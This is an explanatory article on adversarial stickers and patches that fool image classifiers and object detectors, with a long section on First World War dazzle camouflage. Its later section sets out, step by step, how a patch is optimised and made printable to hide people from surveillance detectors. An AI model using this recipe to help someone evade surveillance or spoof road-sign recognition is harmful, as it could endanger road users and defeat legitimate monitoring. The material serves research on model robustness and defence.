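# Adversarial stickers and visual camouflage against image recognition

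## What is an adversarial sticker, and what does it attack?

An adversarial sticker is a printed pattern that makes an image-recognition system err when it is in the camera's view. The system may miss a person, read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, or report an object that is not there. Researchers compute these patterns to fool one or more models, then print them on paper or cloth or paint them onto a surface. They call a pattern that fills one limited area an adversarial patch, and a pattern that covers a whole surface, such as a jacket or a car body, an adversarial texture. Unlike ordinary camouflage, these patterns don't have to fool people. Most are easy to see, and a person can still recognize a stop sign with a garish square taped to it.

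In the best-known demonstration, from *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana and a notebook on a table. VGG16, a widely used image-recognition network, classified the photograph as "banana" with 97% confidence. The researchers then put a small printed sticker on the table and took another photograph without moving the banana. VGG16 classified the new photograph as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

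### From pixels to a label

A model receives a digital image as a list of numbers. A grey pixel is one number, say from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour pixel is three numbers. A colour image of 416 by 416 pixels, a common size in this research, is therefore about 519,000 numbers.

VGG16 is a classifier, a model that gives one label to a whole image. It multiplies the pixel values by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this over many layers. The last layer produces a raw score for each possible label. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1, and the model outputs the label with the highest probability. During training, a program computes a loss for each image, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability,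 and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

The classifier assigns one label to each image, even when the image shows two objects on a table. Brown and colleagues suspected that their sticker exploited this limit, because the network has to learn which item stands out most and an optimised pattern can stand out more than any real object.

### From pixels to boxes

Most camera systems that monitor streets or steer cars have to locate and count objects. They do this with an object detector, a model that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A box consists of four numbers, two for its position and two for its height and width.

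YOLO, a family of fast detectors common in studies of adversarial patches, illustrates how a detector computes its score. In the original design, *You Only Look Once* (2015), the model divides the image into a grid, and each grid cell proposes a few boxes. The model gives each box a confidence number that reflects how likely the box is to contain any object and how well it fits that object. It then multiplies this number by the probability of each class, assuming an object is present. A box with a confidence of 0.9 and a 0.8 probability of "person" scores 0.72 for "person".

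The grid produces far too many boxes. YOLOv3, a later version, outputs 10,647 per image, according to *Daedalus* (2019), and nearly all of them cover nothing of interest. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023) gives a two-step algorithm for removing the excess. First, the program drops every box whose score is below a set threshold. Second, in a step called non-maximum suppression, it keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the best box still left until none remain. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

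Not every detector works this way. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first pick out regions that might hold an object and then label each region. Detectors built on transformers, such as DETR, learn to output one box per object, so they don't need non-maximum suppression. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, present a version of YOLO that can also skip this step, though they add that most detectors of the older convolutional type still rely on it. All of these designs give each box a score, and the user chooses a threshold below which a box doesn't count. A patch can therefore hide a person by pushing the scores of the boxes around that person below the threshold, even if traces of the person remain in the model's calculations.

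### Two ways to count the damage

Suppose a street photograph shows ten people. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector draws eight "person" boxes, and six of them fit a real person. Its precision, the share of boxes that are right, is 0.75, and its recall, the share of people it found, is 0.6. At a threshold of 0.2, the detector might draw fifteen boxes, nine of them right, which raises recall to 0.9 but lowers precision to 0.6. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds, and it ranges from 0 to 1. A box usually counts as fitting if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5, and papers call the resulting score AP@0.5. The stricter score of the COCO benchmark, a standard collection of labelled photographs, averages AP over ten minimum IoU values from 0.5 to 0.95, so APs from different papers may not be comparable.

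In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked 11 detectors with patches designed to hide people, computed separately for each detector. Without a defence, the mean AP@0.5 for "person" was 0.31, ranging from 0.65 for YOLOv7 to 0.05 for a DETR-type detector. DETR-type detectors do not use non-maximum suppression, so omitting that step evidently does not protect a detector by itself.

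The other common figure is the attack success rate, the share of images or video frames in which the attack has its intended effect. It is less consistent across studies than AP because each study defines the effect for itself. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that counted a success only when the attack suppressed every box in the image. Other studies look at one victim. The rate also depends on the score threshold for a detection. If a patch lowers a person's score from 0.9 to 0.45, the attack succeeds at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.4. AP doesn't depend on a single threshold, but it mixes two kinds of harm, since it falls both when a detector misses people and when it draws boxes around nothing. Neither figure can be converted into the other.

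### Faint changes everywhere

The research began with changes too small to see. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network labelled correctly and used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, labelled every altered photograph in one set "ostrich", though the average change was under 1% of the range from black to white. They named such inputs adversarial examples. The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted change and produces a wrong output.

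The crafting matters. Szegedy and colleagues tested a network on images of handwritten digits altered either by their computed changes or by random noise more than ten times as strong. The network got none of the adversarial examples right, but it still got about half of the noisy digits right, even though they were barely readable.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the attacker's task its standard form:

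$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. The attacker looks for the change δ to the image, within the set S of allowed changes, that makes the loss as large as possible. The weights, which training adjusts to reduce the loss, stay fixed during the attack. When the change must be faint, S usually contains every δ that alters no pixel value by more than a small limit ε.

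### Large changes in one place

A patch solves the same problem with a different S. The attacker may change nothing outside a small region and anything at all inside it. If m is a mask, with a 1 for each pixel in the region and a 0 elsewhere, and p is the pattern, the attacked image is

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Brown and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2017, and they had a practical reason for it. Attackers usually work out a faint change for one particular image. Researchers had already found faint changes that carry over from one image to another, but these too alter every pixel, so the attacker still needs a way to alter the whole picture. A patch can be prepared in advance for scenes the attacker has never seen, and anyone with a colour printer can use it. (They optimised theirs for its average effect over many images,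 positions, sizes and rotations.)

A toy classifier helps show why a handful of pixels can be enough to change a model's answer. Its input is a grey image of 100 pixels, all at 0.5. Half the pixels have a weight of +0.1 and half a weight of −0.1. The model multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the results, adds a constant of 0.15, and returns "sign" if the total is above zero. Here the weighted pixels cancel out, so the total is 0.15 and the model returns "sign".

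Now suppose we lower each pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and raise each pixel with a negative weight by 0.02, a change no one would notice. Each pixel lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, so all hundred lower it by 0.2. The score is now −0.05, which flips the answer. Alternatively, we could change only five of the hundred pixels, setting each to 0 or 1, whichever lowers the score. Each of the five moves by 0.5 and lowers the score by 0.05, so together they lower it by 0.25.

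| Change to the image | Pixels changed | Change per pixel | Shift in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint, random directions | 100 | 0.02 | about 0.02, up or down |
| Faint, worst direction | 100 | 0.02 | 0.2 down |
| Patch, worst direction | 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 down |

In the first row, random noise is much weaker than a computed change because most of its pushes on the score cancel out. The second row illustrates a rule from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). With n pixels and weights of average size w, the worst change of ε per pixel shifts a linear score by ε × w × n, so the shift grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays equally faint. By the same calculation, a patch covering 4% of the image does as much damage in this toy example as a change of 0.02 to every pixel.

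Real linear models do fail like this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and changing the images in the worst direction, at a fairly visible strength of 0.25, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also argued that deep networks are fragile because they too behave almost linearly, but this claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which the original image and its adversarial version lay in different linear pieces of the network, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The toy model shows fairly well how small changes add up and how a few big ones can match them, but it is at best an incomplete explanation of why deep networks fail.

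Brown and colleagues' optimised patch worked much better than an ordinary photograph of a toaster, which they pasted into their test images as a control. They were too optimistic in predicting that an object detector, which can name several things at once, would label the patch a toaster and still detect everything else. Later attacks hid objects from detectors even when the patch was far away from the object, according to *DetectorGuard* (2021), which therefore treats patches on, near and far from the object as separate threats.

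### What the attacker wants

A classifier can only get the label wrong, but a detector can fail in more ways. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks on detectors by three goals. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object, either because the confidence score drops too low or because the model mistakes the object for background. A misclassification attack leaves the bounding box in place but changes the label, for example from stop sign to speed-limit sign. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object where there is only background. Other papers call these attacks vanishing, miscategorisation and fabrication.

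A few attacks fit none of these categories. *Overload* (2023) lists a fourth goal, mislocation, in which the label stays the same but the box shifts. Some attackers also make a detector produce so many false boxes that non-maximum suppression becomes extremely slow. In face recognition, a dodging attack stops the system from recognising the wearer, while an impersonation attack makes it identify the wearer as one specific other person, which is a narrower target.

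### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights. Nguyen and colleagues place grey-box attacks in between, where the attacker might know the model's design but not its weights or training data.

"Black-box" covers two different situations. In one, attackers can send images to the target, read the boxes and scores it returns, and improve the pattern by trial and error. In the other, they never query the target. They build the pattern on models they own and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on a model it was not made for. Brown and colleagues ran the second kind of test, optimising a patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth. The patch worked, but it had to be larger than a white-box attack on a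 single image would need. White-box results are useful as a worst case, which is why Zheng and colleagues chose that setting for their benchmark, but they are a poor guide to what an outsider could do with a printed pattern against a system whose model is secret.

### Pasted in or printed out

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, distinguish digital attacks, which alter pixels after the camera has recorded them, from physical attacks, which alter the object before it is photographed. The pattern in a physical attack must still work after being printed and captured by a lens and sensor, across different distances, angles and lighting conditions.

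Many patch experiments are nevertheless digital, because pasting a pattern into thousands of stored photographs is easier than carrying a printed one around outdoors. Simulation is a compromise between the two. One group rendered stickers on images of road signs with varied positions and lighting, though Nguyen and colleagues point out that the group never checked how closely the renderings matched real photographs.

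Zheng and colleagues filmed physical versions of 30 types of patch with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, from a range of angles and at five levels of light. As the camera moved back to 9 metres, the AP for "person" rose from about 0.60 to 0.85, which means the patches became much less effective. Brighter light also weakened them. In 2017, Brown and colleagues tested their printed sticker on a phone app whose model they had not used to design it. The sticker had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They guessed that this was because they had not optimised the pattern for printing.

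## Did dazzle camouflage work on the people it was meant to fool?

Late in the First World War, Britain painted more than 4,000 merchant ships and about 400 warships in large, clashing geometric shapes, a scheme the Admiralty called dazzle painting. It cost £2.5 million, which Meese and Strong (2025), in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on*, convert to more than £225 million in 2024 money. The United States painted over 1,200 ships. The patterns were meant to mislead German submarine officers looking through periscopes, but after the war the British and US navies disagreed about whether they had worked at all.

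### Kerr's patches and Wilkinson's false courses

The idea of breaking up a ship's shape with paint predates dazzle, and was first meant to make ships harder to see. In September 1914 John Graham Kerr, a zoologist at Glasgow, sent a memorandum on reducing ships' visibility at a distance to Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy. Kerr wanted crews to paint the shadows white, so that guns and upper works would look flat, and to break up the outline of hull and masts with big irregular patches of white, as stripes break up a zebra. He called the patches parti-colouring. He thought that matching a ship's colour to its surroundings was useless for so large an object. *The Dazzling Zoologist* (Murphy and Bellamy, 2009) reports that he also hoped to spoil the enemy's range-finding, because he expected fleets to fight at very long range. The Admiralty circulated his memorandum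 that November but left each commander free to ignore it. Some ships got patches, but hardly any had their shadows painted white, and in 1915 the navy returned to plain grey.

By 1917 submarines were the main danger. They had sunk a fifth of Britain's merchant ships by the end of 1916, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the British Wanted to Camouflage Their Warships, They Made Them Dazzle*, and in January 1917 Germany lifted its remaining restrictions on submarine attacks. Norman Wilkinson, a marine painter serving in the naval reserve, argued that light and weather at sea changed too much for any paint to hide a ship. In a July 1917 letter quoted by Meese and Strong, he instead proposed extreme contrasts of colour and shape that would deceive the attacker about the ship's size and course. He later explained that he mainly wanted to mislead the submarine's crew when they first sighted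 the ship, so that they would take up a bad firing position.

When an Admiralty committee met in 1919 to decide who had invented dazzle, Kerr agreed that nothing in his letters had suggested an illusion about a ship's course.

Wilkinson's unit tested its designs on small wooden models. In *Shape recognition for ships*, Bekers, De Meyer and Strobbe describe the apparatus as a table with a boxed periscope at one end, a painted background at the other and a turntable halfway along. The artists used removable paint and put translucent screens in front of the periscope to imitate haze. They judged the results by eye. No wartime report now in the public domain measures how far a design misled anyone.

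### Why the course mattered

A torpedo of the period ran at about 35 knots, so an officer had to aim ahead of a moving ship. Let v be the ship's speed and u the torpedo's. Let α be the angle between the ship's course and the line from the ship to the submarine: 0° for a ship heading straight at the submarine, 90° for one seen side-on, 180° for one heading straight away. The officer must then aim ahead of the ship by an angle β, where

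$$\sin\beta = \frac{v}{u}\sin\alpha$$

The distance to the ship doesn't appear in this formula, so an error in range doesn't spoil a torpedo's aim as long as the ship stays within reach. The simulations in *Dazzle camouflage* (Lovell, Sharman and Meese, 2024) also assume this. (Range could matter indirectly, because officers sometimes used it to work out a ship's speed.) Kerr's plan to confuse range-finders therefore made more sense against guns than against torpedoes, and Wilkinson sensibly chose to disguise the ship's course.

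An illusion about a ship's course protects it much better on some courses than on others, and least when it is side-on. If a 120-metre ship is 1,000 metres away, approaching at 45° and 12 knots, an officer who misreads the angle as 75° will send his torpedo nearly 40 metres ahead of the bow. If the same ship is side-on, at 90°, and he misreads the angle as 60°, the error is still 30°, but the torpedo hits about 12 metres from the stern.

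### The wartime record

In 1918 the Admiralty compared the fates of painted and unpainted ships.

| | Dazzle ships | Other ships | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 1.47% | 1.12% | sailings |
| Sunk | 43% | 54% | ships hit by a torpedo |
| Hit amidships | 41% | 52% | ships hit by a torpedo |
| Over 5,000 tons | 38% | 13% | ships in each group |

The dazzle ships were much bigger, as the last row shows, which weakens both the evidence against dazzle in the first row and the evidence for it in the next two. A big ship is a more tempting target and can often survive more damage, so size alone might explain why submarines attacked dazzle ships more often and sank fewer of those they hit. Fewer hits amidships might mean worse aim, but they might also be due to speed, because large ships tend to be faster and a given error about course matters more against a fast ship.

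The rows also cannot be combined into one verdict. The attack rate is a share of all sailings, while the sinking rate is a share only of the ships that a torpedo hit. Neither rate measures the share of attacks that missed, which should have risen if dazzle made submarines misjudge a ship's course. Wilkinson hoped dazzle would keep submarines out of position, which should have meant fewer attacks. Dazzle ships were attacked more often, but again the difference in size could be responsible.

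The American figures lack something more basic. Lieutenant Harold Van Buskirk, one of the organisers of the US programme, reported in 1919 that the country had painted 1,256 ships between March 1918 and the armistice in November. Among American merchant ships of 2,500 tons or more, 78 unpainted ones sank in that time and only 18 painted ones, of which torpedoes accounted for 11, collisions for four and mines for three. Admirers of dazzle often repeated that under 1% of the painted ships had been lost. (Eleven out of 1,256 is 0.9%. All eighteen would be 1.4%.)

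But nobody gave the number of unpainted ships. If there were 2,000, 78 losses would be a rate of 3.9% and dazzle would look excellent, but with 10,000 the rate would be 0.8% and dazzle would look useless. Even the right total would not be quite enough, because a ship painted in October was at risk for only a few weeks after it was painted.

Total shipping losses don't show whether dazzle worked either. According to figures used by Lovell and colleagues, German submarines sank, damaged or captured 1,523 Allied ships in 1916, 3,725 in 1917 and 1,649 in 1918. The drop followed the introduction of dazzle, but also the Allies' adoption of escorted convoys in mid-1917. Bekers and colleagues report that a British committee set up in September 1918 found no case in which paint had changed the outcome of a torpedo attack, and warned that dazzle might even endanger a ship in convoy in some weather.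 The committee did think that crews felt safer on painted ships.

Submarine officers disagreed about whether dazzle camouflage worked. One U-boat captain recalled mistaking a single ship for several until she was within half a mile, and said her dark stripes made her stern look like her bow. Others said they needed to see only the masts and funnels, which paint on the hull did not disguise.

### Blodgett's model ships

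Blodgett (1919), in *Ship Camouflage*, his undergraduate thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the first known attempt to measure dazzle's effect on observers. He used a viewing theatre built by American camoufleurs, with a canvas sea that rolled on a belt, four painted skies, daylight lamps and a fog machine. The 1:384 scale models carried twelve of his own designs, based on false perspective. Six observers viewed them through a periscope from a simulated distance of 1,100 to 2,200 yards and set a dial to each ship's apparent course. Each design appeared at two angles under each sky. Blodgett estimated that a 15° error in judging course would upset a torpedo attack, but he wanted his designs to produce at least 18° because conditions in the theatre were artificial.

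He seemed to find a much larger effect, with an average error of about 60° in some conditions, compared with almost none for models painted plain grey or black. Taken at face value, this would make dazzle a great success.

Meese and Strong checked Blodgett's tables and found that in 19 of the 288 entries, the reported error did not equal the difference between the true and estimated angles. Many of his averages were also wrong. His whole conclusion depends on a comparison with plain ships, but nobody knows who judged those ships, how often, or in what sky conditions. Blodgett also averaged the size of the errors and ignored their direction. If one observer judges a ship's course 20° too far to the left and another 20° too far to the right, their average error by his method is 20°, even though the paint has not shifted the apparent course either way on average.

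His averages also mixed up two quite different mistakes, and it took another experiment to separate them.

### Twist and the pull of the horizon

Lovell and colleagues scanned a model of the liner *Mauretania* and rendered it at sea with six paint schemes. One was plain grey, another copied a ship painted on Kerr's principles, a third copied Wilkinson's design for the *Mauretania*, and a fourth simplified that design. The last two used circles that shrank towards the bow, arranged regularly in one and scattered in the other. Texture looks smaller and denser as a surface recedes, so these circles should make the bow seem farther away than it is. Sixteen people, including one author and eight members of an online sailing group, used their own computers to turn a small icon to match the course of the ship in each picture. Most of them judged 174 images.

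The shrinking patterns made the bow appear to turn away from the viewer, an effect the researchers call twist. The regular circles produced about 10° of twist. The historical designs had much less effect. Wilkinson's *Mauretania* pattern produced only about 1° more twist than plain grey, and Kerr's produced practically none.

Another, larger error had little to do with paint. People tended to see a ship as sailing parallel to the horizon, even when it was heading as much as 30° towards or away from them. Meese and Strong explain that perspective fades with distance, so a far-off ship angled somewhat towards the viewer has almost the same silhouette as one angled away by the same amount. A viewer who can't tell the two apart will make the smallest error on average by guessing that the ship is side-on. This bias was strongest for the plain grey ship.

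The pull and the twist can add together or partly cancel, depending on the ship's direction. With a pull of 30° and a twist of 10° away from the viewer, a ship approaching at 45° appears to be at 85° because both errors push the same way. A ship moving off at 135° appears to be at 115° because the twist cancels part of the pull. The total errors are 40° and 20°. Their average size is 30°, which equals the pull and leaves out the twist. Half the difference between them is 10°, which is the twist.

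This is roughly what Meese and Strong did with Blodgett's data, after removing 40 faulty or extreme entries. They also ran a new experiment to supply the control his lacked. They took six of his photographs of painted models, edited copies to make the ships plain grey, and asked 16 people to judge both versions with a protractor.

| Ships judged | Twist away from viewer | Pull towards horizon |
|---|---|---|
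| Blodgett's models, in the reanalysis by Meese and Strong | 7.2° | 24.4° |
| Four patterns tested by Lovell and colleagues | 7.0° | 30.6° |
| Photographs of Blodgett's painted models | 0.5° | 19.4° |
| The same photographs, edited to grey | −2.7° | 19.4° |

(The reanalysis row leaves out one of Blodgett's twelve designs, which did not fit the principle. The paper's abstract gives the pull as about 19° to 23°.)

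The pull was the same with and without paint, which makes Blodgett's near-perfect results for plain ships very hard to believe. The paint still shifted the apparent course by about 3° in the photographs, and in the old data the twist went the expected way for all twelve designs, which would happen by chance once in 4,096 times. But 7° is less than half of what Blodgett thought necessary. The two modern papers agree, which is encouraging, though they are not fully independent because Tim Meese is an author of both.

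Lovell and colleagues then simulated torpedo attacks using the errors they had measured. The patterned ships fared little or no better than the grey one. The patterns added twist but weakened the pull, which had given the grey ship much of its protection, and the two errors worked against each other on half of all courses. Dazzle did better when the researchers assumed a more expert enemy. Participants with more years of sailing showed less pull but just as much twist. A strongly twisting pattern, which few wartime designs had, might therefore have protected a long, fast ship from an experienced officer firing from a distance.

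Dazzle could still have had some other benefit. Both modern experiments helped people to tell the bow from the stern, and Lovell and colleagues also discarded answers more than 90° out, so neither experiment was a good test of the confusion that the U-boat captain described. Dazzle might also have made officers less consistent without biasing them in one direction. The errors in the photograph experiment were about as scattered for painted ships as for grey ones, which gives little sign of such an effect, but the experiment was not designed to test for it. Real submarine officers also watched a moving ship, often for a long time, with a book of silhouettes to hand.

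Paint can also distort perceived speed, but hardly at the speed of a ship. In *Dazzle Camouflage Affects Speed Perception*, Scott-Samuel, Baddeley and colleagues (2011) showed people moving patterns on a screen and found that dazzle changed how fast the patterns seemed to move, especially at high speeds. The fast patterns crossed the view at about 20° per second, like a Land Rover doing 90 km/h at a distance of 70 metres. A 100-metre ship at top speed covers only 0.7° per second when seen from a kilometre away. At that rate an officer barely sees it move and has to work out its speed by other means.

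### From the periscope to the detector

Dazzle is now often cited as a forerunner of patterns meant to fool machines. The artist Adam Harvey named his make-up designs against face recognition CV Dazzle, and in May 2026 pictures appeared of Russian trucks in dazzle-like stripes, supposedly meant to confuse drones.

The comparison between dazzle ships and adversarial patches is partly fair. Both are easy to see, and their makers gave up hiding in order to spoil one particular judgement by one kind of observer. The methods are also slightly similar, since Wilkinson's artists painted a model, looked at it through the periscope and repainted it, somewhat as a black-box attacker makes repeated queries. But the artists could manage only a few tries, and each gave them a visual impression rather than the number an attacker gets.

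Dazzle and adversarial patches target different judgements, though. Dazzle was meant to distort a person's estimate of a ship's course, and an officer who was 10° wrong still knew he was looking at a ship. A patch is computed to make a detector miss an object or mislabel it, and the detectors described earlier don't estimate course. Twist works because people rely on shrinking texture as a cue to depth in ordinary scenes, whereas a patch only has to change the model's output and needn't mean anything to a person. Evidence that a pattern misled sailors is therefore not evidence that it would mislead a detector, or vice versa.

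In 2016 Bekers and colleagues tested dazzle on an image recognition program. They rendered two wartime ships with and without their dazzle paint and used an older type of program, which finds distinctive points in a picture and compares them with those in its training images. In bright weather it recognised the plain ships 72% of the time and the dazzled ones 56% of the time. In fog the gap seemed to close. The researchers called the difference promising, but they describe a test set of only 20 images for the two ships, so it amounts to just a few images.

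A bigger problem is that the training images included 40 renderings of those same two ships, all unpainted. The program had not been trained on the dazzled versions, so any unfamiliar paint might have lowered its score just as much. The experiment would have needed to include the same ships in another unfamiliar pattern to separate the effect of dazzle from that of novelty.

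## How is a patch computed so that it survives printing and a moving camera?

Computing an adversarial patch is much like training a network, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the pixels of the patch change. The attacker's program pastes the patch into many photographs, distorts it at random each time, measures how well it fools the model, and adjusts its colours slightly. The program adds the distortions because a printed patch never reaches the model looking exactly as it did on screen.

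### The loop

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) wanted to make a cardboard square, about 40 cm on each side, that would hide the person holding it from YOLOv2, an early version of the YOLO object detector.

1. Fill the patch with random colours.
2. Run the detector on a collection of pedestrian photographs and note where it finds people.
3. Turn the patch by up to 20° either way, resize it, change its brightness and contrast, add noise, and paste it onto each person.
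4. Run the detector on a batch of these altered photographs and record how strongly it still detects the people.
5. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to the patch, which gives, for every pixel, how fast the score would rise if the pixel became brighter.
6. Move each pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the score, then return to step 3 with new random distortions.
7. Once the score stops falling, print the patch.

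Step 5 uses backpropagation, which is also used to adjust the weights during training. It works backwards from the score through the network to the pixels of the photograph, and then through the distortions to the pixels of the patch. If shrinking the patch blends four of its pixels into one pixel of the photograph, each of the four receives a quarter of that pixel's gradient. Every distortion has to let gradients pass through it in this way. The attacker doesn't need labelled photographs, because the detector marks the people in step 2.

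At a threshold of 0.4, YOLOv2 found only 26% of the people with the best patch pasted onto them, compared with 87% with a pasted square of random noise. Covering part of the body therefore explains only a small part of the effect. (Without any patch the figure was 100%, because the researchers used the detector's own findings as the correct answers.) Thys and colleagues also filmed a printed patch and thought it worked quite well, but they gave no success rate. The holder had to keep it in the right position, since the program had always pasted it at the centre of the person.

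### Averaging over many views

The distortions in step 3 are a form of expectation over transformation (EOT), a method that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Earlier adversarial images often stopped working after a slight turn or a change of viewpoint. EOT includes such changes in the optimisation and looks for the image that works best on average:

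$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, and ŷ the wrong label the attacker wants. T is a range of transformations, such as rotations and changes of light, and t is one of them, drawn at random. P is the probability the model gives to ŷ, d measures the visible difference between the two images, and λ sets how much that difference counts. 𝔼 is the average over T. A program cannot try every possible transformation, so it estimates the average from a new random sample at each step.

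Suppose the sample contains only a bright view and a dim view, and one pixel has a value of 0.50. The gradient is now of the wrong label's log-probability, which the attacker wants to increase. The pixel's gradient is +0.6 in the bright view and −0.8 in the dim view. With a step size of 0.2, the possible updates are as follows.

| Views used | Gradient | New pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| Bright only | +0.6 | 0.62 |
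| Dim only | −0.8 | 0.34 |
| Both, averaged | −0.1 | 0.48 |

The program darkens the pixel slightly, although the bright view alone would have brightened it. To a first approximation, this change lowers the log-probability by 0.012 in the bright view and raises it by 0.016 in the dim one, so the average gain is very small. A pixel with gradients of +0.5 and +0.3 would move four times as far. Over many steps, the patch fills up with features that help in most views, while details that help in one view and hurt in another hardly develop.

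Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT on 1,000 photographs, giving each a random wrong label as its target. Inception-v3, a widely used classifier, gave the target label in 96.4% of simulated views, which included rotations of up to 22.5° either way. For solid objects, they treated rendering a 3D model as one more transformation, and the success rate fell to 83.4%.

Researchers 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. In 100 photographs of each, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. It labelled the baseball an espresso 59 times and a baseball 10 times. The program that computed the patterns had simulated colour errors, because colours varied between prints, and lighting from half to double strength.

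EOT doesn't guarantee that a patch will work in views outside the chosen range, and a wider range generally requires a more visible change. According to Wei and colleagues, the contribution of each transformation was often unclear, so Sava and colleagues tested 13 of them separately in physical experiments. Other researchers photograph the real object under many conditions instead of simulating them, which is more realistic but takes a lot of work for each new object.

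Recent methods add effects that the early simulations left out. *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks* (2026) simulates the blur that comes with distance. It also makes the pattern self-similar, so the patch can still work when the camera is too close to capture all of it.

### The toaster sticker

Brown and colleagues used EOT to make a separate sticker rather than to alter an existing object. Their objective was

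$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

where A is the operation that transforms the patch p by t and pastes it into photograph x at location l. The average now also runs over photographs and locations. The term for visible difference is gone, because a sticker doesn't have to resemble anything.

The sticker that changed VGG16's classification from "banana" to "toaster" was made with a version of this optimisation that used five classifiers at once, including VGG16. The researchers measured how success depended on size by pasting patches of each size at random places in 400 test photographs. They recommended keeping the printed sticker within 20° of upright. They also disguised patches by pulling the pattern towards a tie-dye design and cutting it into a peace sign, and these versions remained largely effective.

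### Penalties for noise and unprintable colours

A pattern computed on a screen can contain details that a camera loses and colours that a printer can't reproduce. Thys and colleagues therefore minimised a sum of three terms:

$$L = L_{obj} + \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv}$$

The first term is the detector's score, and the weights α and β set the strength of two penalties, both of which they credit to Sharif and colleagues' 2016 work on printed eyeglass frames. The total variation penalty compares each pixel of the patch with its neighbours below and to the right:

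$$L_{tv} = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \sqrt{d_{\text{below}}^2 + d_{\text{right}}^2}$$

The two d's are the differences in value between a pixel and those two neighbours. A pixel of 0.9 adds 1.13 to the sum if both neighbours are 0.1, but only 0.07 if they are 0.85. The penalty therefore favours smooth areas over speckle. Cameras have trouble capturing sharp differences between adjacent pixels, according to *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022). Image and video compression can weaken a patch further, according to *Ti-Patch* (2024).

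The non-printability score measures how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour in a set C that the printer can reproduce:

$$L_{nps} = \sum_{p_{patch}} \min_{c \in C} |p_{patch} - c|$$

For example, a pure green pixel has red, green and blue values of (0, 1, 0). If the nearest printable colour is (0.1, 0.7, 0.3), the pixel adds about 0.44.

In principle, both penalties weaken the attack on the screen, because the program sacrifices some of the patch's effect on the model to make it smoother or easier to print. The total variation penalty reduces fine detail, but this may not weaken the attack much. Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023) found in *Patch of Invisibility* that a heavier smoothness penalty even improved their attack on a small YOLO model, though they searched among generated pictures rather than adjusting pixels directly.

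The non-printability score narrows the range of colours an attack can use, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) attributes the failure of its printed patches to the narrower range. The patches were meant to make a detector report a stop sign, but its confidence never reached 0.5. But printing changes more than the range of colours, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

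*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) used measured ranges of ink colours to study decals on model vehicles seen from above. In some tests on segmentation models, which label every pixel, limiting the colours to these ranges helped guide the search for an effective decal. This effect was larger than the variation between repeated runs on three of six models. The choice of colours mattered more than their number or vividness. Against object detectors, the two ink sets performed about the same. The controls in those tests suggested that much of what researchers usually count as success in this setting comes from placing any object of that size on the vehicle.

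A patch with a restricted brightness range may also have less margin for printing errors. In *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023), a simulated colour error of 20% reduced the success rate of an ordinary patch from 89.4% to 83.3%, while that of a patch limited to about a quarter of the brightness range fell from 74.2% to 27.3%. Athalye and colleagues simulate colour errors during the optimisation, which deals with printing errors more directly than a penalty does and also works when the printer is inconsistent.

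### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Even a smooth patch usually looks strange. To make a patch that could pass for an ordinary print, attackers use an image generator and search for an input that produces an effective one.

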